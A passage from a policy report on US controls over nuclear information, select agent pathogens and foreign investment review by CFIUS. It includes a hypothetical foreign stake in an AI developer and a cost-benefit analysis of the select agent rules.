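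Secrecy News, the federation's newsletter, called the decision the first of its kind in over twenty years and a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). It later described SILEX as the only such case ever, and then had to publish a correction. The head of the Office of Classification had told the newsletter of at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technology. If specialists in nuclear secrecy could miss a case, the public record is a poor guide to how often the government has used this power.

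Although SILEX was classified, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a commercial plant using it in North Carolina. The commission did so over the objections of arms-control advocates, including FAS, who argued that the process posed distinctive proliferation risks. Secrecy might keep the method from other countries, but a successful plant would still show them that laser enrichment was worth pursuing.

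### Fusion and information from public sources

The definition of Restricted Data only partly covers fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. The Act defines atomic energy to include energy from any "nuclear transformation", so a hydrogen bomb is an atomic weapon and its design is Restricted Data. A fusion power station that used only forms of hydrogen as fuel would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, so the part of the Restricted Data definition about producing energy wouldn't cover it. Research for such a station could still become Restricted Data if it revealed how to design a weapon.

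The regulations handle this by distinguishing between techniques. They set a presumption that work on magnetic confinement, which holds the hot fuel in place with magnets, is open. There is no such general presumption for the other main approach, which uses lasers or other means to compress small pellets of fuel and has more in common with weapons physics. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, a private company's fusion research raised the question of who controlled its results. When Congress added a definition of "fusion machine" to the Act in 2024, it addressed the radioactive material such machines produce but did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

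Information assembled entirely from public sources is a harder case still. Under Part 1045, a large collection of unclassified facts can become classified through its "selection, arrangement, or completeness", and two harmless facts can become secret when combined in a particular way. This is reasonable because the published literature on weapons contains errors and guesses, and a person who works out which claims are right and how they fit together may have done the difficult part of the job.

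A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm that something in print is accurate or classified, because that would tell readers which claims to trust. The Department of Energy will consider declassifying leaked information if the disclosure is authoritative enough.

The regulations require anyone who plans to publish material that might contain Restricted Data to have the department review it first, with no exception for people without clearances. A historian working only from library books could therefore have to submit a manuscript without access to the department's detailed guides to what is secret, which it gives only to people with a need to know. In practice, the department can hardly review manuscripts it doesn't know about, and an author who refuses to cooperate can force the government to go to court. Quist found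 only one case in which the government had sued to stop a private party from disclosing Restricted Data. It sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 and dropped the suit after others published essentially the same information.

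## Controlling possession: biological select agents

The select agent rules control dangerous pathogens and toxins as physical material, and mostly don't restrict what scientists know and publish about them. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a federal list. With a few exemptions, anyone who wants to keep, use or transfer one must register with the government. Congress began regulating transfers in 1996, and possession only after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

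### From transfer to possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a Maryland supplier of microorganisms. A telephone operator at the company became suspicious and alerted the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, and police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before anyone could revive them. Harris said he was researching a book on germ warfare.

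No law prohibited owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors first accused him of receiving stolen property. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, for deceiving the supplier, and received 18 months' probation, as The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported. At the time, laboratories needed no licence or registration to send each other pathogens and didn't have to report the shipments, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2013).

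Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. According to *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, the proposed rule was meant to record where the agents went, track who acquired them, and alert the authorities if someone tried to get one without permission. Because the rules covered only transfers, a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to report it.

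In October 2001 someone mailed four letters containing anthrax. The attack made 22 people ill and killed five of them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. Later that month Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which created two possession offences. One applies to anyone who holds a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. The other bars a "restricted person" from having a select agent for any reason. Restricted persons include people charged with or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people who have been committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism.

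In July 2002 prosecutors charged Tom Foral, a University of Connecticut graduate student, with unjustified possession. His professor had told him to clear out a freezer, and he had kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003). The FBI came across the vials during a visit. They posed no direct threat to health, but officials argued that someone might have grown anthrax from them. The PATRIOT Act punished wrongful possession but did not give the government a record of who possessed what.

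The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 filled that gap by requiring registration. HHS implemented it that December through an interim final rule, which becomes binding before the agency has answered public comments on it. The rule was published in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002). The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) explains that the government then fell behind on background checks and, in November 2003, began issuing provisional registrations to give the Attorney General more time. The final rules came out in March 2005.

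### What a laboratory must do

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) administers HHS's rules, which are in Part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gives their text as of August 2026. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) administers the Agriculture Department's parallel rules for threats to animals (Part 121 of title 9) and plants (Part 331 of title 7). Some agents, such as anthrax, threaten both people and livestock. A laboratory that wants to work with these "overlap" agents can apply to either agency.

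A laboratory first applies for a certificate of registration. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location, named agents and specific activities. The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who has to be physically present on site and ensure that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory needs approval before it changes its staff, its agents or the work it does with them.

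Everyone with access to a select agent must pass a security risk assessment, which the FBI carries out for the Attorney General. HHS or Agriculture must refuse any restricted person. They may also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime or of working for a foreign power. Access includes the ability to obtain an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. Approval lasts at most three years.

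The laboratory must also write security, biosafety and incident response plans, and test each in a drill every year. Cleaners without approval need an escort wherever they could reach an agent. Records must show who took each sample out of long-term storage and when it went back. Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any of these records.

CDC or APHIS must approve each transfer in advance, and the recipient's registration must cover the agent. The approval lapses after 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and notify the government immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late. A laboratory that loses an agent must tell the select agent programme and the police at once, even if it has already found it.

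Registered laboratories need separate approval for some experiments. For example, they need it to make a select agent resistant to a drug if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. This requirement is the main way Part 73 restricts research itself, as well as who may hold the material.

The exemptions cover ordinary medicine and small-scale work. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it secures the agent, reports it, and destroys or transfers it, usually within seven days. A researcher can hold up to 500 milligrams of tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, without registering.

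A laboratory or scientist whom the government turns down can appeal to the HHS Secretary, whose decision counts as "final agency action", the Administrative Procedure Act's term for decisions that people can challenge in court. Congress has largely barred exporters from bringing such challenges.

### Listing criteria and Tier 1

HHS lists an agent if it has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Under the 2002 Act, the department must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work. It must also consider the needs of children and other vulnerable people. The Act doesn't mention the research that a listing might discourage, though HHS may add criteria of its own. The HHS list has 36 entries and the overlap list has eight, and Agriculture keeps further lists of agents that threaten animals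 and plants.

The lists also determine who commits a crime. The ban on restricted persons applies to the agents that HHS lists in Part 73, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2007). When HHS adds a virus, it therefore extends a criminal offence without a new vote in Congress, which is a good reason to require HHS to publish the list and take comments.

President Obama's Executive Order 13546 (2010) led HHS and Agriculture to create a stricter category, Tier 1. It covers the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage (*Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review*, Federal Register, 2012). Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, which also has even stricter rules of its own.

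| | Every select agent | Tier 1 adds | Smallpox adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI security risk assessment | The laboratory's own check of suitability before access, then continuing monitoring and reporting by colleagues | Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with it unescorted |
| Barriers | Locked storage, away from public areas | At least three barriers, and intrusion alarms when the space is empty | At least four barriers, including a perimeter fence |
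| Response to intruders | Written procedures for removing them | Police or guards within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold intruders until they arrive | Trained guards on site at all times |

Monitoring staff addresses the threat from insiders, whom locks cannot stop. Five months before Obama's order, the Justice Department had closed its investigation of the 2001 letters, concluding that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A one-time check of criminal records and immigration status would probably not have identified someone like him. His colleagues might have noticed a change in his behaviour, and the Tier 1 rules require laboratories to have a way for staff to report such concerns.

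HHS and Agriculture must review their lists at least every two years, but a review can take much longer. In the latest one, the first public notice came in 2020, the proposed rule in January 2024 and the final rule that December. In its Federal Register proposal (2024), Agriculture read the two-year deadline leniently, saying that the review had begun within two years of the end of the previous one.

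The changes took effect on January 16, 2025. The departments removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can spread to people. They also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, and HHS decided against adding hantaviruses. APHIS (2024) said removing regulatory barriers would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics. So officials consider the burden on research when they revise the list, even though the Act doesn't require them to.

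They had proposed wider changes to the rules in January 2024 but deferred them. CDC revived one on September 8, 2026, proposing that anyone who discovers an unregistered select agent must report it immediately on a new form. The comment period runs until November 9. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary from a training company, the government knows of at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. In some cases a scientist had left without handing over his samples, and in others the label used an obsolete name. These discoveries point to a basic weakness in controlling possession, since inspectors can check only the freezers they know about.

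### Theft and misuse at home

The argument for the rules is that the easiest way to get a dangerous pathogen is often from a laboratory that already has it. If the government knows which laboratories those are and who works there, it can make theft harder and trace a missing sample. This argument is fairly strong for smallpox, which no longer occurs in nature, but weaker for anthrax and plague, which do. Part 73 exempts agents that nobody has removed from their natural environment.

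The encryption controls and Restricted Data rules were meant chiefly to keep a capability from foreign governments. Harris was an American buying from an American company, and the Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax case worked for the US Army. The select agent rules therefore apply to everyone in the country, though some foreign nationals are restricted persons. Foreign investment review applies only when the buyer is foreign.

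Part 73 also went through much more of the ordinary regulatory process than the other controls. The CDC posted the 2002 rule for public review with an estimate of its costs (Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*), although the rule took effect before HHS had answered the comments. HHS's final rule of December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) followed a full comment period and includes sections on alternatives and on the analysis that Clinton's order on regulatory review requires.

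This openness was possible partly because the list reveals little, since any microbiologist knows that plague is dangerous. The sensitive facts are which laboratory has it and how the building is guarded. The 2002 Act protects such details from public-records requests but, unlike Clinton's 1996 encryption order, leaves the rule itself open to argument.

### Hard cases for a list

With a list, a laboratory can usually tell whether the rules apply to it, but organisms don't always fit neatly under the listed names.

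Part 73 covers a listed virus whether someone grew it from a sample or built it from synthetic DNA, and it covers genetically modified versions of listed agents. It also covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a person can possess a select agent before any virus exists. But the clause on DNA and RNA does not mention bacteria, and it does not cover fragments that cannot produce a virus. Someone who orders fragments and joins them needs to register only once the result meets the definition of a select agent, and the government may have no way of knowing when that happens.

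Close relatives of listed agents are harder to regulate. HHS lists the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak but not SARS-CoV-2, which caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The omission makes sense because registering laboratories could do little to contain a virus that was already infecting people everywhere. But a scientist could combine the two viruses, so in November 2021 HHS added hybrids of them as a separate entry. The list can also be too broad. HHS lists monkeypox virus but exempts one of its two main branches, provided the laboratory can show which branch it has. HHS can make such adjustments only for relatives it has considered. A newly discovered or engineered virus could be as dangerous as a listed one, but laboratories would not have to register to hold it until HHS amended the rule.

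Part 73 doesn't cover a genetic sequence stored only as data, because it defines synthetic nucleic acids as molecules. In October 2005 scientists published the last parts of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. HHS added the reconstructed virus to the select agent list that month, but the sequence stayed public. Anyone may download it, but using it to make the virus requires registration. Under a rule modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, the sequence itself could have been secret from the start. Controlling the virus but not the sequence protects scientific discussion, but it relies on the virus remaining difficult to make from the data.

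### Defining research by its outcome

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 on biological research. The policy that followed, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), leaves Part 73 unchanged but prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven ways include making an agent spread more easily, making a vaccine less effective against it, and recreating an extinct agent. The prohibition does not depend on a list of pathogens, whereas earlier policies relied on a limited one (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

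This definition can cover a virus that nobody has named yet, but it requires scientists to predict what an experiment will do. Before applying for funding, a researcher must state in writing whether the work meets or might meet the definition. Work that might meet it goes to a new federal review body if an agency is considering funding it. Work has "potential" if experts would expect the dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts will disagree about that. A researcher who fails to recognize and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

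SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports an objection from the American Society for Microbiology that the categories are so broad that stopping the research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. This is plausible, because researchers sometimes have to alter a virus to learn which changes would defeat a vaccine. The policy lets reviewers weigh such benefits, but the agencies' guidance is not due until November, so it is too early to say how strict reviewers will be.

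The funding ban is also narrower than Part 73. It does not bind a private laboratory that takes no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping such work everywhere would require a new statute. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Instead, the White House will convene a group to monitor developments that combine biology and AI. The policy does apply if a researcher seeks federal money to build one of those designs in a laboratory.

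## Controlling ownership: foreign investment review by CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses one deal at a time. The danger of a purchase can depend on who the buyer is, so CFIUS has no list of forbidden purchases comparable to the list of select agents. President Ford created the committee in 1975. In 1988, Congress gave the president the power to block deals through section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and the president soon delegated the reviews to CFIUS.

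Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other full members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus the White House's trade and science offices. Agriculture joins for deals that involve farming. Some of these members have reason to want foreign investment, which the United States has traditionally welcomed.

The argument for controlling ownership is that an owner can do harm without exporting anything. An export licence covers particular goods or know-how, but an owner can choose what the company researches, read its customer records, or close the only factory that makes a part the Navy needs.

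### How a review works

The committee can review deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, some purchases and leases of property near sensitive sites, and some smaller investments. Filing is usually voluntary. Companies file to get a "safe harbor", which means the government can't normally reopen a cleared deal unless the companies misled it or broke an agreement. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely, and the committee looks for unreported deals. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible ones, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings.

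A case can go through five stages:

1. **Declaration.** The companies may send a short form, which the committee assesses within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, say that it cannot decide on this information, or start its own review.
2. **Notice and review.** Companies can also begin with a full notice. The committee then has 45 days to review the deal.
3. **Investigation.** If officials need more time, they can take another 45 days, and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or a foreign government's control go to this stage unless officials determine that they will do no harm.
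4. **Mitigation.** The committee can clear a deal on conditions, which it negotiates or imposes.
5. **Referral.** If conditions won't solve the problem and the companies won't give up, the committee can send the case to the president. He has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. He can prohibit the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell.

These limits add up to at most 120 days from the notice, but the wait can be much longer. Companies that run out of time can ask to withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the deadlines. They also stop running when Congress fails to fund the government, as happened from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

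A mitigation agreement might deny the foreign owner access to certain technology, require the company to store data in the United States, or guarantee supplies to the government. Officials must be able to verify that the company is complying. A review of a single deal can therefore lead to years of supervision, and at the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions.

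The committee can review a purchase years after it closes. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, which makes equipment for showing many video feeds across a wall of screens, in 2020 without telling the committee, which asked for a notice in 2024. In July 2025 President Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell. Suirui missed the deadline even after an extension, and in February 2026 the Justice Department brought the first lawsuit to enforce such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). In May a federal court decided to put Jupiter under a receiver while the case continues. By then Suirui had owned Jupiter for more than five years, long enough to acquire most of its know-how.

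### The test for blocking a deal

The president must make two findings before he prohibits a deal. He must find "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also find that other laws do not, "in the judgment of the President", give him adequate and appropriate authority to protect the country. The law firm MassPoint quotes these requirements in an analysis of the Nippon Steel case.

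The evidence must be credible, but it need only show that the buyer "might" do something that "threatens" harm, and the statute sets no minimum probability. Congress set a higher standard in 1980 for restricting information about reactor security. A low standard is easier to defend for foreign investment, because a new owner has no record at the company to judge.

The second finding makes section 721 a last resort, at least in principle. If export controls would already stop the buyer from taking a technology abroad, the president is supposed to rely on them. He doesn't have to show that his emergency economic powers would be inadequate, because the statute excludes them from the comparison. But the finding depends on his own judgement, and presidents typically state it in a single sentence of the prohibition order.

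The committee has to do more work than that. Before it imposes conditions or refers a deal, it must analyse the risk in three parts, which CFIUS defines as follows:

- **Threat** is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security.
- **Vulnerability** is how far the nature of the US business exposes national security to harm.
- **Consequence** is the potential effect on national security if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

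According to the committee, the threat in Suirui's case was that a listed Chinese military company indirectly held an interest in the buyer and could appoint one of its directors. The vulnerability was that military and infrastructure systems used Jupiter's products, and the consequence was that someone might compromise those systems.

CFIUS also publishes a matrix that applies the three terms to eight kinds of risk, including technology transfer, personal data and loss of supply. The matrix has no legal force, and it describes threat more broadly than the definition does. A buyer can pose a threat by showing "intent and capability" to do harm, or by taking actions that could result in harm. A buyer with no hostile intent could therefore count as a threat if its ordinary business decisions might leave the government short of something it needs.

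### TID businesses and the export-control lists

Since a 2018 reform, the committee has been able to review some investments that don't give the investor control. The target must be a "TID US business", where TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data. The investor must also get something beyond a financial return, such as access to unpublished technical information, a board seat, or a role in decisions about the sensitive parts of the business.

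A business counts under "technology" if it works with critical technologies, which the committee's regulations define using lists that other agencies keep. These technologies include everything on the Munitions List, many dual-use items on Commerce's list, certain nuclear equipment and material, select agents, and the "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under the Export Control Reform Act. So when the health department adds a virus to the select agent list, it extends the committee's power over investors in companies that work with that virus. The committee doesn't have to write its own list, but a dangerous new technology isn't "critical" until another agency has listed it.

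The lists also determine many of the mandatory filings. In general, a company with a critical technology must file if it would need an export licence to send that technology to the investor. Companies must also file when an investor acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a TID business and a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of that investor.

### What the committee did in 2025

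CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations in 2025, according to its August 2026 annual report to Congress. It cleared 92 of the declarations outright and investigated 114 of the notices. It adopted conditions for 25 notices, or 12 per cent, and 15 of those deals went ahead under a mitigation agreement.

Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or the companies rejected the ones it proposed.

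Companies withdrew 28 per cent of notices after an investigation had begun, up from 23 per cent in 2024. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, thinks the government shutdown probably contributed to the rise. Another firm, Kirkland & Ellis (2026), sees a growing risk of bad outcomes and cites the rise in abandoned deals and four presidential decisions in two years. The presidential decisions are the better evidence for that view, because withdrawals during investigations were even more common in 2022, at 30 per cent, and no president blocked a deal from that year.

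Prohibitions are still rare. Only nine of the 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025 led to a presidential decision. Presidents have prohibited at least eleven deals in all:

| Order | Buyer | American business |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, George H. W. Bush | China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation | MAMCO, a maker of aircraft parts |
| 2012, Obama | Ralls, a Chinese-owned company | Wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon |
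| 2016, Obama | Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese fund | The US business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment |
| 2017, Trump | Canyon Bridge, a fund with Chinese backing | Lattice, a chip company |
| 2018, Trump | Broadcom, then based in Singapore | Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones |
| March 2020, Trump | Beijing Shiji | StayNTouch, a maker of hotel software |
| August 2020, Trump | ByteDance | Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok |
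| 2024, Biden | MineOne, a Chinese-owned company | Land for cryptocurrency mining near a missile base in Wyoming |
| January 2025, Biden | Nippon Steel | U.S. Steel |
| July 2025, Trump | Suirui | Jupiter Systems |
| January 2026, Trump | HieFo, which a Chinese citizen controls | The chip business of Emcore |

Of the eleven buyers, all except Broadcom and Nippon Steel had Chinese owners or backers. The table leaves out deals that the committee stopped without a presidential order. In 2019, for example, Grindr's Chinese owner agreed with the committee to sell the dating app.

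### How "national security" widened

The committee used to review few deals, and it imposed conditions mainly where the security interest was obvious, such as when a company owned by a foreign government wanted to buy a defence contractor. It now reviews hundreds of deals a year. The law professors Eichensehr and Hwang call this expansion "national security creep" in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023). Reviews now also cover deals involving property or personal data, and investments that don't give the investor control.

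Some concerns about foreign ownership of technology companies are decades old. In 1987 the Reagan administration objected when Fujitsu, a Japanese company, tried to buy the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and Fairchild called off the sale. Fairchild already had a French-controlled owner, but the administration was worried about Japan's growing strength in chips.

The law sets no outer limit on what counts as national security. The U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* doesn't define the term, except to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. Section 721 lists factors for the committee to consider, starting with domestic production needed for national defence and ending with any others that the president or the committee thinks appropriate. In 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14083, which directed the committee to consider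 supply chains, technological leadership, cybersecurity and sensitive data. He also directed officials to look at investment trends across an industry, so a purchase that seems harmless alone can look worse as part of a series.

Eichensehr and Hwang's main practical objection is to the uncertainty that CFIUS review creates. Companies usually pay lawyers to draft contracts carefully to avoid later trouble, but careful drafting is little help against a secretive review that may come after the deal has closed. Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control* adds that this uncertainty deters investors, who can take their money elsewhere. Eichensehr and Hwang also ask whether allies that have copied the American system, with American encouragement, will use it against American investors.

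The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *CFIUS* is more sympathetic to the wider reading. It presents reviews of deals in healthcare, data and emerging technology as a way to protect the country against risks that can sound far-fetched. Grindr is a good example. The app could be a security problem even without a defence contract, because it held users' locations and, for some, their HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use to blackmail a soldier or an official.

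This defence is convincing when someone can explain how the purchase would lead to the harm. It is much weaker when applied to the claim that "economic security is national security". Eichensehr and Hwang quote that claim from the Biden administration and find a similar one under Trump. If any loss of economic strength counts as a security harm, almost every large foreign takeover is a security matter. The three-part risk analysis should prevent that, but the committee keeps its analysis of each deal confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it does.

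### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $15 billion, including debt. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale. Biden and Trump also opposed it, in an election year when U.S. Steel's home state of Pennsylvania was closely contested. The committee could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025.

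The security argument was that a foreign owner with mills elsewhere might cut production in the United States, leaving less steel for defence and infrastructure. The committee could legitimately consider this, since domestic production is the first factor in section 721. A threat is much harder to identify. Japan is a close ally, and the case against Nippon Steel didn't depend on any wish to harm the United States. The case fits only a looser meaning of threat, in which a buyer's business decisions could result in harm. An American owner could close the same mills for the same reasons, and U.S. Steel had warned that it might close some if the sale fell through.

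Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase in June, after the companies signed a national security agreement. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. The government received a "golden share", which carries vetoes but no claim on profits. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly because the administration had threatened to use its veto.

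The vetoes over production address the fear behind Biden's order, and they suggest that a total ban was unnecessary. Other terms are harder to justify. Section 721 allows conditions that reduce a risk arising from the deal, and it is hard to see how the location of the headquarters affects the supply of steel for defence. The government also gained powers over U.S. Steel that it doesn't have over American-owned steelmakers. The companies had a strong reason to accept these terms, because they would have lost the deal otherwise.

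### A foreign stake in an AI developer

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund wants to buy 5 per cent of an American company that develops frontier AI. The stake gives no control, so CFIUS can review it only if the developer is a TID business. The developer might qualify because of the personal data it holds. It would qualify under "technology" only if the export-control lists cover something it develops, regardless of how capable its model is.

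The committee can't review the investment, whatever its size, if the fund gets no board seat, no unpublished technical information and no say in decisions. The fund might still have influence, because a developer that expects to need more money has reason to keep its investors happy.

If the fund asks for a seat on the board, the committee can apply its usual analysis. The threat would depend on the fund's ties to a rival state. The vulnerability would include the developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The committee could bar the fund's representatives from accessing the weights or attending technical meetings, and send auditors to check compliance. These familiar conditions suit the problem of an investor who might steal secrets.

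CFIUS reviews would do little about dangers that do not depend on who owns the company, such as a model that helps a customer plan an attack. Because conditions must address a risk arising from the deal, the committee could not properly use a 5 per cent stake to demand safety tests of every model. After the U.S. Steel agreement, though, a developer that badly needed the money might accept such a demand without contesting it.

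Foreign investment review also can't stop a developer from giving its model away. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that investment controls don't apply to open-source software because people can use it without any transaction. A foreign laboratory can download a model with published weights without buying a share in the company that developed it.

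## Whether anyone weighed the costs and benefits

All four regimes cost money even when they stop nothing. Companies pay lawyers to prepare filings, and some scientists abandon research because the paperwork isn't worth it. The best estimate of these costs was for the select agent rules, because the health department had to show its estimate to the laboratories that would pay. For encryption, the best-known figures came from critics of the controls and the companies they restricted. Nobody seems to have made a full estimate for Restricted Data or foreign investment review.

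### What the select agent rules cost

In 2002 CDC estimated that its interim rule would cost about $41 million a year. By the time the final rule came out in March 2005, laboratories had worked under the interim rule for more than a year, so CDC could use their actual spending. It cut the estimate to $16 million, mainly because fewer institutions had registered than it expected, according to the Federal Register notice. CDC had warned as many people as possible about the rule, and many of them, including Botox users, had nothing to register.

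The $16 million figure combines a first-year cost of $36 million with $14 million in each later year, averaged over 20 years at a discount rate of 7 per cent. At 3 per cent it would be about $15.4 million, which is only slightly lower because most of the costs recur every year. The $16 million works out to about $46,000 a year for each of the 350 registered institutions.

Several universities told CDC that its figures were far too low. They reported first-year costs of $1 million to $4 million and as much as $700,000 a year after that. CDC replied that the highest figures came from a state system of ten schools, and that the cost per school matched its own estimate if five or six of them were affected. That answer was fair, but CDC's response to one university was less convincing. The university expected to spend over $1 million initially, about 40 per cent more than CDC had assumed for a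 typical facility. CDC said the university had not supplied enough detail to check the claim, but CDC could have sent its own inspectors to check it.

The larger dispute was over lost research. One commenter argued that the true cost would far exceed $100 million a year if CDC counted lost research and indirect costs to institutions. CDC declined to estimate either, calling any figure highly speculative. It acknowledged that about 200 institutions had destroyed their agents or given them away instead of registering, but thought most had harmless reasons. Some had finished their research, for example, and some hospitals had used the agents only for quality testing and could switch to others. CDC also expected that if one university dropped a project, another would take it up. This is plausible for federally funded work, but CDC relied on its experience of registering laboratories and gave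 no count of the projects that had stopped, so dozens of the 200 institutions might have lost research even if most did not.

The estimate could not have changed the main decision, since Congress had already required registration, though CDC dropped some paperwork in the final rule, such as recording when each person left a secure area. HHS again included a statement of costs in a 2017 revision, using the existing requirements as the baseline. That is normal practice, but it means officials can assess each new requirement without ever asking whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

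### A break-even calculation

CDC described the benefits of the 2005 rule in words and gave no probability of an attack. It did list some costs of the 2001 anthrax letters: more than $23 million to clean one Senate office building, about $2 billion in lost postal revenue, and up to $3 billion for the postal service to clean its buildings and buy equipment to sanitize mail. These add up to roughly $5 billion, which is enough for a break-even calculation:

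$16 million a year ÷ $5 billion = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points a year.

So the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a similar attack by 0.32 percentage points, or prevents one such attack about every 310 years. Adding $10 million for each of the five deaths would raise the loss by only 1 per cent. Other assumptions matter much more:

| Yearly cost of the rule | Loss from one event | Cut in yearly probability needed | Same as preventing one event every |
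|---|---|---|---|
| $16 million, CDC's final estimate | $5 billion | 0.32 percentage points | 310 years |
| $41 million, CDC's 2002 estimate | $5 billion | 0.82 percentage points | 120 years |
| $100 million, if critics were right about lost research | $5 billion | 2 percentage points | 50 years |
| $16 million | $1 trillion, an assumed figure for a severe pandemic | 0.0016 percentage points | 62,500 years |

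The $5 billion is uncertain. Some of the lost postal revenue went to couriers and other services, so the country lost less than the postal service did. If the postal revenue is left out of the total, the rule would need to cut the yearly chance by about 0.53 points. But CDC gave no figure for lost productivity in the wider economy, and including it would make the rule easier to justify.

The calculation also leaves out how likely an attack was to begin with. If a similar attack would otherwise happen once in 50 years, the yearly chance is 2 per cent and the rule must prevent about one attack in six to break even. If it would happen once in 200 years, the rule must prevent nearly two out of three. If it would happen only once in 400 years, the rule can't break even on these attacks even if it prevents all of them.

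The calculation also doesn't show that the rule would have stopped the 2001 attack it uses as an example. An FBI check would probably have cleared the Army scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the letters, so that attack is a poor guide to what the 2005 rule could prevent. The case for the rule is stronger for outsiders who try to order or steal a pathogen, and for contagious diseases that could do far more than $5 billion of damage. A reader who thinks a laboratory theft could start a pandemic will find the rule worth the money under almost any estimate of its cost.

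### Research output after the rules

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested CDC's claim that little research would disappear. They examined the scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

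The field grew after 2002. More organisations took part, and research did not concentrate in a few dominant laboratories, although the team had expected it to. But scientists entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Most strikingly, the number of papers per $1 million of research funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

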